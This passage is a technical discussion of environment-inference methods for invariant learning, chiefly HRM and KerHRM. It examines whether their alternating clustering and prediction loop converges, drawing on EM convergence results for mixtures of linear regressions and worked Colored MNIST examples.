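Comparing HRM and KerHRM with their one-pass versions showed how much accuracy came from the first split into environments and how much from revising it. The papers on GIL, FOIL and DynaInfer do not include this comparison, so they offer only indirect evidence that repeating the steps helps.

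Li and colleagues tracked GIL's test accuracy during training, along with a score for how compact and well separated its clusters were. Both rose together, which they interpret as the method's two parts helping each other. But both would probably rise during training even without feedback between the parts. A version with frozen clusters would have been more informative.

The closest comparison for DynaInfer is with random environments, which gave about 900 times its error on predator-prey data. DynaInfer's networks also start with no information about the sources, so revising the environments is clearly essential after an arbitrary start. Revision might add much less after a careful first clustering, such as one that fits simple equations to each trajectory and groups the similar ones.

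FOIL's experiments include EIIL, which splits the data only once. Adding EIIL to RevIN lowered the error on the flu data and at the first transformer site, made almost no difference on exchange rates, and raised the error at the second site from 0.236 to 0.343. FOIL did better than EIIL with RevIN on all four datasets, but it also uses a different loss and the vote among neighbors, so its advantage may not come from splitting the data repeatedly.

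*Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* compares fixed environments with ones that the method keeps adjusting. On Waterbirds, adjusting them raised worst-group accuracy from 74% to 78% with a penalty on the variance of the losses, and from 73% to 75% with a method that matches feature statistics. Accuracy stayed at 78% with group DRO, which had performed best with fixed environments.

Mishra and Liu (2022) make the most direct case for repetition in *Repeated Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*. They repeat only EIIL's search for environments. After each split, they train a new ERM model on the larger environment and use it as the reference model for the next split. They show that, under mild assumptions, this captures the spurious correlation better than a single step, and they report better results than earlier methods on artificial and real data.

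Colored MNIST shows why this can work. If the first split separates images by whether color matches the label, color predicts the label perfectly in the larger group, while shape predicts it correctly only 75% of the time. A model trained on that group will rely on color more than the first model did, so it makes a better reference model.

The same process can also reinforce a mistake. With only 5% label noise, the first ERM model learns shape instead of color. The larger group then consists of images whose shape matches the label, so the next reference model relies on shape even more. Repeating this process strengthens whatever the first model learned, so it can't repair EIIL's failure at low noise. HRM's loop instead passes information through the invariant predictor, so it may correct an early error, but only if that predictor is already partly right.

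## What is known about whether the loop converges

Repeating HRM's two steps raises three questions: whether the clustering step converges, whether the best-fitting clusters make useful environments, and whether the alternation between clustering and prediction converges. Statisticians have proved a good deal about the clustering, but mostly under conditions that HRM's data don't meet. A small example shows that the best-fitting clusters can differ from the true sources. Liu and colleagues offer only empirical evidence on whether the alternation converges.

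### What EM guarantees

Liu and colleagues list convergence among their method's limitations and call the analysis of their clustering unsolved. They argue that such an analysis needs a distance between data points, but their method clusters points by how Y depends on Ψ, which can't be determined from a single point.

The likelihood converges in the EM clustering step, though this settles only part of whether the loop converges. In each round, EM uses the current regressions and weights to build a lower bound on the log-likelihood that equals the log-likelihood at the current values. It then moves to the values that maximize this bound, so the likelihood never falls. HRM also keeps σ fixed, so no point can have a density above 1/(σ√(2π)). The likelihood therefore has an upper bound and, since it never falls, must converge. If EM estimated a separate σ for each cluster, a cluster could fit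 a few points exactly, and the likelihood would grow without limit as that cluster's σ shrank toward zero.

Liu and colleagues describe the clustering in KerHRM as "convex", which would rule out EM stopping at a poor solution. The clustering is convex if the regressions are fixed and EM adjusts only the weights, but not if EM also updates the regressions. Swapping the regressions and weights of two clusters leaves the fit unchanged, so if the loss were convex, it would be no higher halfway between the two arrangements. But halfway, both clusters have the same regression, which can't fit better than a single regression on the pooled data, so the loss isn't convex when two clusters fit better than one.

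### Proofs for mixtures of linear regressions

When every cluster has a linear regression, HRM's clustering model is a mixture of linear regressions. These mixtures have their own theory, and several of its main results are older than HRM.

Yi, Caramanis and Sanghavi (2013) proved in *Alternating Minimization for Mixed Linear Regression* that, even without noise, deciding whether two regressions can together fit every point exactly is NP-hard in general. It is at least as hard as deciding whether a list of numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums. Positive results therefore need assumptions about the data, usually that the inputs are independent Gaussian variables with the same distribution in every group.

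Under that assumption, Yi and colleagues showed that a good starting point is enough to recover two regressions exactly. To find one, they average the matrix y²xxᵀ over the data. Its two leading eigenvectors span nearly the same plane as the two true coefficient vectors, and a search of that plane finds a pair close to the true ones. The algorithm then assigns each point to the regression with the smaller error, refits both regressions and repeats. Each round halves the error until the recovery is exact. The proof requires noiseless data and a fresh batch of points for every round. In a simulation with 300 points and 10 features, this start led to exact recovery after seven rounds, while random starts were still far from the answer.

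Balakrishnan, Wainwright and Yu (2014), in *Statistical guarantees for the EM algorithm*, allowed noise, but only for two equally common regressions with opposite coefficients, θ and −θ. Their result requires the noise to be small compared with the length of θ, and EM to start within 1/32 of that length from θ. With unlimited data, each step then at least halves the distance to θ.

Kwon, Qian and colleagues (2018) proved in *Global Convergence of EM Algorithm for Mixtures of Two Component Linear Regression* that a random start is also enough in this symmetric case, at any known noise level. The distance between the estimate and the true coefficients can grow at first, so they tracked the angle between them instead. With unlimited data, this angle shrinks at every step unless it starts at exactly 90 degrees. For example, if the true coefficients are ±(1, 0) and EM starts at ±(0, 1), it never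 leaves that direction, but a random start has zero probability of landing there. Once the noise is larger than the signal, doubling it roughly quadruples both the number of steps and the amount of data in their bounds.

For more than two regressions, the guarantees are only local. In *EM Converges for a Mixture of Many Linear Regressions*, Kwon and Caramanis (2019) proved that EM converges for any number k of regressions, but only if the regressions are far apart and EM starts close to all of them. For groups of equal size, the required separation relative to the noise grows slightly faster than k. The starting error can be at most a fraction of that separation, and the fraction shrinks slightly faster than 1/k.

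These conditions are much stricter when the groups differ in size. In HRM's first simulation, one source is 19 times as large as the other. For two regressions, the theorem then requires about 500 times as much separation as for equal groups. This is a sufficient condition, and EM may well succeed with less separation.

EM can fail from a random start when there are three or more groups. The clearest evidence comes from mixtures of Gaussians, where EM often gets stuck at a poor solution. For example, one center may cover two groups while two other centers share the third. This matters for HRM because if Ψ doesn't help to predict Y, each regression is just a constant, and HRM's clustering is a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the values of Y.

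*Structural Properties, Cycloid Trajectories and Non-Asymptotic Guarantees of EM Algorithm* (Luo and Hashemi, 2025) relaxes some of the conditions for two regressions by letting EM estimate the group sizes as well as the coefficients. It proves convergence from any starting point on a finite dataset, but only when the data has no noise and the two regressions have opposite coefficients. *Global convergence analysis of mixtures of Exponential densities* (2026) still describes the known results as global convergence for two regressions and local convergence for more than two.

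### How far these results apply to HRM

HRM's simulations violate most of these conditions. In the selection-bias data, the sources differ greatly in size, and the selection changes the input distribution, so it is not Gaussian and differs between the two sources. The true relationship is also nonlinear.

Another problem is that the proofs for noisy data assume the noise level σ is known, whereas HRM's user has to choose it. The right value also changes during the loop, because removing Φ from the clustering adds to the noise.

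The published code assigns each point to the regression with the smallest error, as Yi and colleagues do. Kwon and Caramanis note that noise stops such methods from converging to the true coefficients, however much data they have. For example, suppose Y is pure noise with standard deviation 1 and Ψ is useless for predicting it. Assigning each point to the nearer of two constants pushes the constants to about −0.8 and +0.8, although there is only one source. EM with σ = 1 and equal weights would instead bring both constants to 0.

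### What happens when there are too many clusters

In the earlier test with two true sources, KerHRM's accuracy was 69.3% with two clusters, 68.7% with three, 69.8% with four and 66.8% with five. Using the wrong number of clusters mainly made clustering slower.

A theoretical result suggests why surplus clusters slow EM down. *Characterizing Evolution in Expectation-Maximization Estimates for Overspecified Mixed Linear Regression* (Luo and Hashemi, 2025) analyzes EM when it fits two regressions with opposite coefficients to data that contain no such difference, so both coefficients should shrink to zero. If the two regressions start with unequal weights, the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor per step. If the starting weights are equal, progress is slower, and reaching a tenth of the error takes about 100 times as many steps.

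Equal weights also make the final estimate less accurate. Let d be the number of features and n the number of points. When the weights stay fixed, the error is on the order of (d/n)^(1/4) if they are nearly equal and (d/n)^(1/2) if they are clearly unequal. With 10 features and 100,000 points, these are 0.1 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

HRM could face this problem even with the right K, because under Liu and colleagues' assumptions there may be no distinct groups for the first clustering, on all of X, to separate.

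A loop that is converging slowly is also easy to mistake for one that has already converged. If the error after t steps is 1/√t, it is still 0.1 after 100 steps, but the next step reduces it by only about 0.0005. A rule that stops when the estimates hardly change would stop far too early.

### Whether the best-fitting clusters are the true sources

Even if EM always found the best fit, the clusters might not match the sources. This could happen, for example, with two equally large sources where color agrees with the label 90% of the time in one and 80% in the other, if the loop has already removed shape and the clustering uses only color.

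The natural model for a two-class label is a Bernoulli distribution, which gives each cluster j a probability pⱼ that color and label agree. If cluster j has weight qⱼ, the model's overall rate of agreement is Σⱼ qⱼpⱼ. The likelihood depends only on this sum and is highest when it equals 0.85, the rate in the pooled data. This condition holds for the true sources, for a single group, and for a split into agreeing and disagreeing points.

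EM converges in this example after a single step, but its starting values determine where it stops. With equal starting weights and starting rates of 70% and 50%, it stops at 90% and 79%, close to the true sources. With starting rates of 90% and 10%, it stops at 98% and 39%. Both answers fit the data equally well, and more data would not help choose between them.

HRM and KerHRM use Gaussian centers, which break this tie. If color and label are both coded as −1 or +1, as in one of KerHRM's classification tests, the regression for the 90% source predicts 0.8 times the color, and the one for the 80% source predicts 0.6 times the color. The table compares the average log-likelihood per point for the three solutions, omitting a constant shared by every Gaussian fit.

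| Solution | Rate of agreement in each group | Bernoulli centers | Gaussian centers, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True sources | 90% and 80% | −0.42 | −1.00 |
| No split | 85% | −0.42 | −1.02 |
| Agreeing and disagreeing points | 100% and 0% | −0.42 | −0.42 |

With Gaussian centers, splitting the points by whether color and label agree gives a much better fit than splitting them by true source. No label equals 0.8 or 0.6, so the regressions for the true sources miss every point. After the split by agreement, one regression predicts the color and the other its opposite, and both fit the labels exactly.

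Whether EM separates the two regressions depends on σ. A single regression on the pooled data predicts 0.7 times the color, and the labels have a variance of 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 around that prediction. If σ² is below 0.51, moving two identical regressions slightly apart always improves the fit. If σ² is between 0.51 and about 0.81, a small move makes the fit worse but a large one improves it, so EM can fail to separate them if both start near 0.7. If σ² is above about 0.81, a single regression fits best.

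The coding of the labels therefore also matters. If color and label are coded as 0 or 1 instead of −1 or +1, the errors are half as large, and the two thresholds fall to about 0.13 and 0.20. With σ = 0.5, the two regressions then coincide in the best fit, and HRM assigns points to environments at random, leaving no systematic differences between environments for the prediction step to use.

### When pulling the clusters apart helps

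If color really is the variant feature, the extreme split is better for invariant learning than the true sources, because its sharper contrast provides the prediction step with much stronger evidence against using color.

The clustering doesn't need to recover the sources for this to work, because the invariance penalty depends on each group's rate of agreement, not on where each point came from. Even if EM finds the correct rates of 90% and 80%, its probabilities would assign only 51% of the points to the right source, but the groups would still have the right rates.

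But the same split would appear if color agreed with the label 85% of the time in both sources. The prediction step could then discard color even though it is a stable feature. Lin and colleagues' impossibility result implies that we can't tell from the pooled data which case applies.

Some splits that fit the data equally well are harmful even when color is the variant feature. For example, the data can be split into two equal groups whose Bernoulli probabilities depend on color. In the first group, the label is 1 for all red images and 30% of green ones. In the second, it is 1 for 70% of red images and no green ones. Together the groups reproduce the pooled data exactly, but label 1 makes up 65% of the first group and 35% of the second, which makes shape look variant too.

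### Why no single quantity has to improve

The full loop is harder to analyze because its two steps have different objectives. The clustering step maximizes the likelihood of Y given Ψ. The prediction step minimizes the average loss, the number of open gates and the variance of the gradients. Each step also changes the other's optimization problem, so improving one objective can worsen the other.

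The clustering and prediction objectives can both get worse when the loop is working well. Removing invariant features from the clustering can't raise the best possible likelihood, because the regressions could already ignore them. In the two-dimensional KerHRM example, removing the invariant direction raised the error of each source's own regression, even though it made the sources easier to tell apart. Better environments also increase the invariance penalty on a model that still relies on variant features.

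DynaInfer, the method for physical systems, avoids this problem because both of its steps minimize the same prediction loss. *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* proves that this loss never rises from one round to the next. If each assignment of trajectories to environments has only finitely many best parameter settings, every drop is also at least some fixed positive amount. Since the loss can't fall below zero, it can then drop only a finite number of times.

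The proof assumes each round of training finds the exact minimum, which training a neural network doesn't guarantee. As with k-means, the final assignment may be only a local optimum. The alternating algorithm of Yi and colleagues has the same strengths and weaknesses, since its assignments and refits both reduce the total squared error.

A shared objective does not guarantee that the loop converges if the two steps push it in opposite directions. In ZIN, assigning points to environments increases the penalty and training the model decreases it, so the objective's value can rise and fall indefinitely.

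For HRM, Theorem 4.3 shows at most that the loop would stay at the right answer if it got there. The loop can converge to a wrong answer, as in the earlier example where it treated the animal as the variant feature.

The loop can move away from a correct answer. In the earlier single-source example, the weight on Φ is correct after the first round but not after the second. Later rounds repeat the same split and result, so the loop has converged, but to a worse model than it had after one round.

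### What the experiments show

Liu and colleagues tracked KerHRM on Colored MNIST at each iteration. They measured its test accuracy and used the KL divergence to measure how much the relationship between color and label differed between the learned environments. Both rose together, as expected if better environments and better predictors reinforce each other. But as with GIL, further training might have raised accuracy anyway.

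"Heterogeneous Risk Minimization" compares learned environments using Task2Vec, which represents each dataset as a vector so that the distance between datasets can be measured. In one of the selection-bias simulations, the environments were further apart after the full loop than after a single pass. This supports the claim that the loop finds more contrast, but the binary example shows that more contrast doesn't always mean better environments.

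The cases mentioned earlier, in which an extra iteration did not improve the results or made them worse, are less encouraging. In the KerHRM paper, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the clustering is hard to analyze, which makes the feedback between the two steps hard to analyze too, and that they could verify this feedback only empirically.

### Deciding when to stop

If the clustering step uses exact EM updates, a fall in the likelihood indicates a coding mistake or a numerical problem. It also makes sense to try several starting points and keep the one with the best fit, since Yi and colleagues choose their start by comparing the errors of many candidates. This guards against a poor local solution, but clusters that fit well can still make bad environments.

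Running EM for longer eventually stops helping, because the remaining error comes from the limited sample. In simulations by Balakrishnan and colleagues, the distance to the true parameters fell quickly and then leveled off. For mixtures of two Gaussians, they suggest that the number of steps should grow with the logarithm of n/d. The exact number depends on the true parameters, which are unknown for a real dataset.

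The full loop has no comparable check. The pseudocode for KerHRM runs for a fixed number of rounds. Liu and colleagues tracked a divergence on Colored MNIST, but it can't serve as a stopping rule in practice because calculating it requires knowing that color is the spurious feature.

Running the loop until points stop changing environments wouldn't work either if HRM draws each point's environment at random from the cluster probabilities, as the 2021 paper describes. In the binary example with rates of 90% and 80%, two draws from the same fitted model would put only about 51% of points in the same environment both times.
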